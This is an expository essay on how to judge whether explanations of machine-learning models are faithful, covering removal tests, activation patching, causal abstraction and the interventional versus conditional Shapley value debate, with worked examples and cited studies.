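| Retained support | Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image step by step | Score recovers early | Mean |
| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Score stays put | Mean |

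Correspondence tests compare the numbers in an attribution with changes in the score. Some require the numbers to match the changes, while others require only that they correlate with them. Doubling every number in an attribution with an infidelity of 0 would make its forecasts of the score drops wrong but leave its correlation with the actual drops unchanged.

Dependence tests alter the features that the explanation picks out. Suppose the review also calls the film's trailer a "masterpiece", and this word lowers the score for "negative". Removing the word raises the score, so a rationale consisting only of that word has negative comprehensiveness. Yet it could do well on the prediction gap for important features, where a rise counts as much as a fall. The word belongs in the explanation if the explanation is meant to cover anything that influenced the output, but not if it is meant to cover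 only what supported it.

Tests of retained support, which Shanklin and colleagues call "retained support and invariance", keep the chosen features and alter the rest. These tests would also give conflicting results for "masterpiece". A rationale that omits the word can score better on sufficiency, because the model's score for "negative" rises when only the rationale remains, but the prediction gap on unimportant features would penalise it because the model's score has changed.

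### Whether the purpose enters the definition

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers have conflicting tests of faithfulness because they share an incomplete requirement and have completed it differently. All eight tests evaluate explanations by how the model's score responds to altered inputs, which suggests that researchers share a standard rather than holding rival ideas of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. The differences also don't come from errors in measuring a single agreed quantity, because the sufficiency of "dull" is 0.4 and its comprehensiveness is 0 however carefully anyone measures them.

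Shanklin and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on the eight tests. To check anything for accuracy, we need a definite claim, and a highlighted word is not one. Highlighting "dull" could mean that the output depended on the word, or that the word was enough to produce it. A list of numbers could be a forecast of what happens when features change, a ranking, or a selection of the top few features. The requirement that an explanation be accurate doesn't determine which of these it means. They say the explanation's purpose and use have to determine that.

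The second argument is stronger because the gap between "depended on" and "was enough" exists whether or not the eight tests are representative. The agreement among the tests partly results from how Shanklin and colleagues selected them, since the functional admits only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. Tests on internal states don't fit the functional, and someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must describe the internal computation would reject the standard the eight tests share. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a rival conception of faithfulness, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

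Usefulness has a limited role in defining faithfulness. An explanation's purpose determines which question to ask about the model, but the model's scores determine the answer. If the reviewer wants to know whether deleting "dull" would change how the site classes her review, she needs a claim about dependence. A developer worried that a single word can push an otherwise neutral review towards "negative" needs a claim about sufficiency. The claim that the output depended on "dull" is false, and would remain false even if believing it helped the reviewer write better.

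Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show why an explanation's usefulness can't establish that it is faithful. The system highlights input words that supposedly mattered to the model, but it picks random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. People will trust the sensible-looking highlights and reject the odd ones, so they will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Someone could correctly read the highlighted punctuation as a warning that the output is probably wrong, but that warning would not explain how the model produced the output.

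An explanation's purpose can also determine how much error is acceptable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance, so an attribution has to predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. When the tester removes single words from the film review, the attribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) is wrong by 0.3 for both "dull" and "boring". A developer who wants a rough idea of which words the model responds to may accept that error, but an editor who wants to know what a deletion would do should not. The purpose sets the tolerance but doesn't reduce the error, which also makes sense of Jacovi and Goldberg's hope for explanations that are faithful enough to be useful.

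If the claim is left open, whoever issues the explanation can choose it after seeing the test results. A company could highlight "dull", find that the highlight scores badly on comprehensiveness, and report the sufficiency score instead. Readers who took the highlight to mean that the output depended on the word would have received a false explanation accompanied by a respectable test result. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to report which comparisons, assessment and method of combination they used and why these suit the setting. That helps only if readers of the explanation also learn which claim it makes. Readers may have several purposes at once, as with the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse, and those purposes may call for different claims.

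### Inputs unlike the training data

The most common objection to tests that remove features is that they create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a review with half its words missing or a photograph with grey squares over it. If the model's score drops sharply on such an input, the missing part may have mattered, or the model may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New copies trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining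 pixels must therefore have contained most of the information a classifier needs, so the first model's accuracy fell mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

Their solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), is to delete the supposedly important features from both the training and test data, train a new model, and measure how far its accuracy falls. They checked it on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information, using the worst possible ranking, with the useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the four informative features. When they applied the method to photographs, three widely used ways of scoring pixels did no better than a random ranking.

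One weakness of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained model isn't the one being explained. Suppose a developer deletes "refund" from every film review and trains a new model, which learns to use "money" instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so "refund" looks unimportant, even though the original model depended on it and ignored "money". ROAR may also favour some explanations for the wrong reasons. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is.

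In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject the usual form of the objection. They say that, for a single trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

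Hase and colleagues think the main problem is what people take the explanation to mean. Imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To test how important a word is, the tester replaces it with a special blank symbol. The model's whole input is then a symbol that never appeared in its sentiment training, so its score for the blank can't come from anything it learned about sentiment. That score depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the model's random initial weights. These factors affect the measured importance of every word, but people expect that measure to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a phrase they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

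This fits the view that faithfulness needs a definite claim. Replacing a word with a blank is a good way to check the claim that doing so lowers the model's score, but it may not support the claim that the model learned to treat the word as evidence. Lyu and colleagues object that removal tests treat one explanation method, removing things and watching the output, as the truth by which to judge all others. The objection has force unless the explanation was itself a claim about removal, in which case the test checks that claim directly.

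A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing realistic comparisons. Dana's form with a different postcode is an ordinary loan application, and the bank's model was fitted to thousands like it. Text and images offer no such simple substitute. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and compared how accurate the models remained. For one model and dataset, replacing words with a special mask symbol left accuracy up to 10.45 points higher than replacing them with zeros. Filling the gaps with words that another language model rated as likely was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) uses breast MRI scans to examine how much test results depend on such choices. It compares four ways of removing parts of a scan: covering them in black, in white or in the scan's own darkest shade, or leaving them out of the model's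 computation.

Hase and colleagues' own remedy is to include partial inputs in the training data. They add a second copy of every example, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with words missing. Unlike ROAR, this method lets a tester examine individual explanations of the same model that people will use.

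Training on partial inputs also changed the faithfulness scores considerably. Hase and colleagues drew rationales at random and kept the best. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, these rationales scored 55.78 points on comprehensiveness for ordinary models and 31.62 for models trained on partial inputs. They suggest that the higher scores were too easy to get, because strange inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal sends the model's confidence to an extreme. So a model's explanations can score higher only because the model is more erratic when words are missing.

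*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of training as the start of a new approach, in which designers build models so that anyone can measure how faithful an explanation is. The training needs no special architecture, and researchers have applied it to general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. Hase and colleagues caution that it may not remove all influence of the random starting weights. It also doesn't help test explanations of outputs that an ordinary model has already produced. If the film site retrained its classifier on partial reviews, it could test explanations of the new classifier's outputs more reliably, but the reviewer asked about an output of the old one.

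## Matching a model's behaviour and matching its internal mechanism

Suppose the film site's retrained classifier gave every possible review the same score as the old one. Their scores would then depend on the reviews in the same way, but the two classifiers could still compute those scores through different steps. An accurate account of the steps inside the new classifier could therefore be false of the old one.

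Two programs can return the same outputs but compute them differently. Suppose one computes (a + b)·c and the other computes a·c + b·c. Given a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the first adds 2 and 3, multiplies the sum by 4 and returns 20. The second calculates 2·4 = 8 and 3·4 = 12, adds them and also returns 20. If someone explains the 20 by saying that the program first added a and b, the explanation is true of the first program but false of the second. Because the two programs agree on all numbers, faithfulness tests that only compare outputs on altered inputs can't detect the error.

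A tester who can change the programs' intermediate values can tell them apart. Setting the sum of a and b to 6 in the first program makes it return 6·4 = 24. The second program never stores that sum, so the tester can't make the same change there.

### Interventions on internal states

A neural network has thousands of internal numbers, called activations. Unlike the variables in a program, they have no names, so nobody knows in advance which of them might stand for a sum, or what value would stand for 6. Researchers get round this with *interchange interventions*, in which they run the model on one input (the base) but replace some of its activations with those it had on a second input (the source).

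The base inputs for a, b and c are 2, 3 and 4, and the source inputs are 1, 5 and 7. On the source inputs, the first program's sum is 1 + 5 = 6. When the tester swaps this 6 into the base run, the program returns 24, as it should if it adds a and b before multiplying by c. The second program computes 8 and 12 on the base inputs and 7 and 35 on the source inputs. Swapping in the 7 gives 7 + 12 = 19, swapping in the 35 gives 8 + 35 = 43, and swapping in both gives 42. None of these is 24, so the claim that the program adds a and b first fails for the second program.

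Language model researchers call this procedure activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: one on an ordinary prompt, one on a prompt without the relevant information, and one in which the experimenter swaps a component's activation between the two. Putting the activation from the second run into the first tests whether the output needed that component. The reverse swap tests whether the component is enough to restore the output.

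The result of a test can depend on which values replace the neurons' activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. When Yavuz instead replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly moved. Their activations were nearly constant from question to question, so zeroing them had removed something the model needed for all the questions. Zeroing alone would have supported the claim that these neurons stored "Paris", which fails the second test.

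### What-if questions about inputs and about steps

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect such tests with philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. For Woodward, explaining an event means finding what made a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Even a minimal explanation needs a generalisation that is at least roughly true, fits the actual case, and correctly describes some intervention that would have changed the outcome.

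The rule (a + b)·c meets this standard for both programs. If a had been 3, the rule would give 24, and so would both programs. The programs differ only on what would have happened if the stored sum had been 6. Woodward's account therefore requires an explanation to give true answers to the what-if questions it covers, but not to describe a model's internal steps.

Stefan Buijsman applies the account to AI and considers only questions about inputs. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig 2025) lists him among the critics who think the field misuses the word "explanation". In his view, an explanation of an output is a rule that matches the model, to within a chosen accuracy, on the actual input and on at least one other input that gets a different output. A feature attribution doesn't qualify, however useful it is, because it shows which features mattered but not how the output depends on them.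 Dana can work out from the scoring formula that a missed payment would have added ten points, but not from her attribution of 35, 0, 0 and 20. A single counterfactual isn't enough either. Buijsman discusses software that gives one rule for refusing a clerk with an income of 800 and adds separately that an income above 900 would have led to approval. An applicant with an income of 850 can't work out from this what the model would do.

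There is a good case for stopping at rules of this kind. Dana can change her debts or her address, but not the order in which the bank's computer adds her points. Boge and Mosig argue that researchers can find out what a model has picked up on without knowing how it works inside. They cite particle physicists who had trained a network to tell signals from background. Adding quantities derived from physical laws to the training data hardly improved the network, but removing the information about those quantities ruined its performance. The network must have been extracting that information by itself, though the experiments did not show where or how it was stored.

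But nobody can try every input. A third program might look up its answers in a table for numbers up to 100 and return 0 for anything larger. On small numbers, it would seem to follow the rule (a + b)·c. Anyone who looked inside would find the table and know not to trust the rule for larger numbers. So even someone who cares only about outputs can have a reason to ask about the mechanism.

### Causal abstraction

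Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a large network, because we have its weights and the formulas that combine them. But knowing these facts isn't enough to understand why the network behaves as it does. Researchers would like to be able to claim that some simple algorithm describes the network, and the theory of *causal abstraction* makes that claim precise enough to test.

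Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons had the same result. To claim that a network runs this algorithm, a researcher has to supply an alignment. The alignment assigns each variable a separate group of neurons and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable, such as "these shapes match". It may leave some neurons out.

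Call the network L, for low level, and the algorithm H, for high level. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a translation,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same result.

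Suppose the base input is two triangles followed by a square and a pentagon, so the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the output is "false". The source input ends with two squares. The researcher takes the neurons aligned with the second comparison and copies their activations from the source run into the base run. The algorithm would now have two matching pairs and return "true", so the network should too. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Matching behaviour is the special case in which the base and source are always the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and the score is just how often the network's ordinary outputs match the algorithm's.

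The exact definition is all or nothing, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this makes it hard to reason about partly correct explanations. *Causal Abstraction* also gives a graded version, in which researchers choose a measure of closeness, a distribution of interventions and a cut-off.

The shapes network in that paper was built by hand, with a separate set of four neurons for each comparison. Training rarely produces such a clear separation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a trained network in which researchers could find no group of neurons that matched either comparison. They did find a match after rotating the coordinates of a layer, which allows a variable in the algorithm to correspond to a combination of many neurons' activations. The rotation was a modest change, but it raises the question of how much a researcher can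 transform the activations before the transformation, rather than the network, is carrying out the algorithm.

### Many explanations of one network

More than one account can pass even without elaborate translations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

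They first ran every possible *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to the output, with everything else removed, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could stand for the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

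Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but give different algorithms or place one algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

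The larger counts are less alarming than they look, because a circuit passes if it can produce the right outputs on its own. This is a test of sufficiency, and a network can contain several sufficient circuits, just as "dull" and "boring" in the film review were each enough to produce the same 0.6. The test doesn't show which of these circuits the whole network relied on. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions on internal states.

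Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. That reply suits laboratories that have turned towards practical interpretability, but it leaves unanswered which account of the steps is true.

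Some of the conflict may be only apparent. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia language models, which have public training data and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a prompt of the form "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. The researchers grouped words and pieces of words by how common they were in the training data, then ran an automated search for the circuit behind the copying several times for each group. The 75 resulting circuits differed, as if the models copied rare words in one way and common words in another.

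The differences had little to do with frequency. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model but the smallest, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, probably because a network can send the same information along several routes, and a search that deletes connections one at a time has to keep some and drop others. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two different rules, and their method detected two different computations.

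They could see this only by testing circuits that kept just the selected connections. Most studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which made some circuits appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make when looking for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which changed the inputs rather than the method. But a company that submitted such a circuit to a regulator would partly be reporting its analyst's choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a related problem, that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones changes the circuit, and seeks guarantees that it will stay stable. A stable circuit would be more trustworthy, though a different circuit might be equally stable.

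Yavuz measured redundancy directly, with riddles that take two steps. To name the uncle of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". To find out how many neurons such a change takes, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a smaller model for each riddle and copied in the values they had when the question was only about the first step. He then repeated this with all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

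Across three models, the full set of 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. Few cases needed all 12. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer, so neither subset can be called the mechanism. Values copied from an unrelated riddle also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting that answer, regardless of what the new values represented.

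### When the translation does the computing

The program that computes a·c + b·c never stores the sum of a and b, but a tester can construct that sum from what it does store. If the program has stored 8 for a·c, 12 for b·c and 4 for c, the tester can define s as (8 + 12)/4 = 5, which equals a + b. To set s to 6, the tester keeps the 8 and changes the 12 to 16, because (8 + 16)/4 = 6. The program then adds 8 and 16 and returns 24. With this translation, the program passes the test it failed before, and it will pass on every input where c isn't zero. But to find the 16, the tester had to multiply 6 by 4, which is the step the program was supposed to perform.

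Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen very generally. If translations can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to recover the input.
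- For each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a translation can recover the input from a layer, it can run the algorithm itself and then select a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this in experiments. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, Kristi gives something away, and a language model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in untrained Pythia models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. With a complicated, non-linear translation, the models matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of swaps. A perfect score therefore can't show that a network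 runs an algorithm if the researcher has put no limit on the translation.

Researchers usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which rules out the trick with the constructed sum. Once the program has its two products, it only adds them, and no linear mixing of the stored numbers will make it multiply 6 by 4. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear translations came close to a perfect score only after full training, as one would hope if they were finding something the model had learned.

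The limit to linear translations is justified only if networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly, but they also mentioned small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that do store information that way. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned some of the task.

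Another safeguard is to test the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear translation on names it hadn't been trained on, it did badly, so it had evidently not found a general variable for the order of names. They argue that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. But generalisation isn't enough, because the formula for the constructed sum generalises perfectly to new numbers and still attributes an addition to a program that never performs it. Researchers also have to limit what the translation may compute.

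### Which level "the mechanism" names

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions for a mechanistic explanation, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also sets out. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the wider system, such as the procedure that picks each word from the network's probabilities. It must refer to real entities inside the model. It must trace a continuous chain of steps from cause to result, so a correlation or a general law is not enough. Finally, it must make predictions that could turn out false.

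The explanation "It added a and b, then multiplied by c" meets all four conditions for the first program. The rule (a + b)·c makes testable predictions but gives no chain of steps, so it is not a mechanistic explanation of either program. This doesn't refute Buijsman, because he is asking what any explanation of an output needs, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining one kind of explanation.

The condition about real entities raises the question of whether the constructed sum counts as real, since anyone can calculate it from the second program's memory. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss three conditions under which part of a system represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information to do its task, and the part can get the thing wrong. The constructed sum meets the first condition but not the second, because the program's only remaining step is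 to add 8 and 12, which doesn't use the number 5. On this view, the sum is in the tester's formula and not in the program.

A program can still have more than one true description. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a computer whose hardware changes bits of memory while carrying out instructions in assembly code, a language one step above the hardware. Describing the instructions leaves out detail about the bits, but the description is true. Researchers can make a description coarser by ignoring some variables, merging several into one, or merging some of a variable's values. Both descriptions can be faithful if the coarser one predicts the effects of interventions on its own variables. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly argues that accounts of networks in terms of neurons, learned features or circuits describe the computation at different scales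 and are compatible.

The coarser description can even be the better explanation. Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. Saying that it pecked because the card was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Because the card was red" is less specific but correctly implies which other cards the bird would have pecked at. Yao, whose classification of explanations also builds on Woodward, likewise holds that different kinds of explanation correspond to different interventions and that none can replace the others.

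This tolerance has limits. A single explanation can cover both programs if it describes only their inputs and outputs, which are the same. But their arithmetic steps differ, and only one program adds a and b. Someone who wrongly says the second program "first added a and b" can't defend the statement as a high-level description, because "first" is a claim about the order of the steps, which a higher-level description would have to leave out.

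The choice of level is hardest when a network follows a simple algorithm almost all the time. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that compares pairs of shapes correctly except for one mismatched pair, which puts it in the state it normally has for a match. To fit the network exactly, the algorithm needs an exception for that pair. They suggest that the simple algorithm may still explain more, partly because it lets us describe the odd case as the network misrepresenting the shapes. The two algorithms agree on most outputs, but the simple one predicts an answer for that pair that the network didn't give, so a faithful explanation of the error has to include the exception.

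## Explaining the model and explaining the world it predicts

To explain the shapes network's error, we have to describe the network, since nothing about a mismatched pair of shapes makes it match. But people often ask about a model to learn about what it predicts. A bank's analyst may want to know why people default, and a cancer researcher may train a model only to find out which genes matter. The best-known way of calculating feature attributions gives different numbers depending on whether it describes the model alone or the model together with the data, so one set of attributions may not serve both purposes.

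### Shapley values for two features

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the features as the players and the output as the winnings. They also need a function v(S), which is the output they would expect from the model if they knew only the features in the set S. Someone can learn two features in either order, and a feature's *Shapley value* is the average of what it adds in each:

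φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

The two values add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. Aas, Jullum and Løland explain in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) that this is the only division that distributes the whole total, treats equal contributors equally, gives nothing to a player who never contributes, and stays consistent when two games are combined. With more features, the average covers every possible order. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so software such as SHAP usually has to estimate the values.

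The formula doesn't define v, and there is more than one reasonable way to treat a feature as unknown. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so people with a high x₁ usually have a high x₂ too. For a person with a value of 2 for both features, the model outputs 2.

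The *interventional* version keeps the known features fixed and draws the unknown ones from the whole population, ignoring any link between known and unknown features. If we know only x₂, we draw x₁ from the whole population, and the expected output is the population average of 0. The *conditional* version draws the unknown features from people who share the known values. Among people with x₂ = 2, the average x₁ is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

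| Known features | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The interventional Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

and the conditional ones are

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2

φ₂ = ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

The conditional version gives 40 per cent of the credit to x₂, a feature the model never uses. The arithmetic is correct, because knowing x₂ helps someone guess the output. The rule that gives nothing to an idle player, one who never changes v, doesn't apply because x₂ raises v from 0 to 1.6. But if someone changes x₂ and reruns the model, the output is still 2, so the 0.8 is false as a claim about which inputs the output depended on.

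In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) imagine this model in two settings. In a court, x₁ is whether a convict is a repeat offender, x₂ is race, and the output is the risk of another offence. They think the explanation should give x₁ all the credit, to show that the model did not use race. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. Here they would give obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

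The hospital argument relies on more than the correlation between obesity and a high heart rate. The correlation would be the same if a third factor caused both, and then losing weight might not help. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal relations would be more intuitive, but say that people often don't know them. They propose splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes through other features. In the worked example, the 1.2 for x₁ is all direct and the 0.8 for x₂ all comes through x₁. A convict who saw the split could tell that the model hadn't used race, but the direct parts alone, 1.2 and 0, no longer add up to the output.

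### Loans and leukaemia genes

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general. They tried both on two tasks, one about a model and the other about biology.

For the first task, they trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict defaults on loans from the site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with the average for all applicants, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking had credited features correlated with the ones the model relied on, and changing those correlated features had little effect.

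This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, β(x − μ), which is exactly how much the score changes when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment is also a poor guide to what applicants can do, because one of the features was age, which they cannot change. But it shows why a lender that picks the reasons for a refusal letter by Shapley value should not use the conditional version.

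For the second task, Chen and colleagues used activity measurements for 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking at every point in the list. If the lasso picked the wrong gene from a correlated group, the conditional method could still give credit to the right one.

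Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the explanation's purpose. An applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist doesn't care which of several equally good models training happened to produce, so the explanation should be "true to the data".

They also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features, to the same data. Its interventional values did about as well as the lasso's conditional values, and fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. This weakens the case for using the conditional version even in biology, because a biologist can instead choose a model that suits the question and explain that model faithfully.

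### The dispute over missing features

Before Chen and colleagues proposed this division, each version had defenders who thought it was the correct one. The researchers who introduced SHAP in 2017 defined it with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, their software assumed the features were independent, which in practice gives the interventional version. Aas and colleagues set out to correct this approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) replied that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They cited Aas and colleagues' work as an "improvement" they wanted to discourage.

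Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs are the causes of its output. A person's real characteristics may be linked, but a user can change one of the numbers that represent them in a program without changing the rest. To measure what an input contributes, we should therefore set its value and leave the others as they would normally be. Conditioning on the input instead changes what we expect the other inputs to be, so the result mixes their effects with its own. This argument requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer.

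Aas and colleagues reply, in effect, that features in real data are very rarely independent, so an explanation that assumes independence can be badly wrong. They trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts and sorted the features into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most according to their method and lowered it the most according to the standard method. They trust their own answer more, though nobody knows the true values for that model.

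Both teams also ran experiments in which their own version was more accurate, but they measured accuracy against different standards. Aas and colleagues measured error as distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured error as distance from the interventional value, β(x − μ). Neither set of experiments can show which quantity people should want.

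Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". The interventional version, like the faithfulness tests that remove words, runs the model on inputs unlike its training data. For example, if one feature is always the product of two others, sampling it separately produces impossible combinations. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate between real people but behave differently on such inputs, so that the attributions make them look fair.

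The conditional version avoids those inputs, but its results depend on which features the analyst chooses to include. In the worked example, leaving out x₂ raises the value for x₁ from 1.2 to 2, although the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with a linear model trained on health survey data to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received credit and the other features' shares shrank. They consider this useful because credit for a feature left out of the model, such as race, can alert an auditor that the model may rely on stand-ins for it. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, two auditors with different feature lists would get different results for the same model.

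By 2026, writers on the subject mostly treated the interventional and conditional versions of Shapley values as answers to different questions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the interventional version measures how the prediction would change if someone set a feature to its baseline value, and the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature. The paper concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes Shapley values should name the version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version, so many users get it without choosing it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every missing feature independently,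 which makes unrealistic inputs even more common.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what explains an output. The objection about strange inputs is a reason to distrust some interventional numbers, but it doesn't justify assigning a share of 0.8 to a feature the model ignores.

### When the data are right about the correlations

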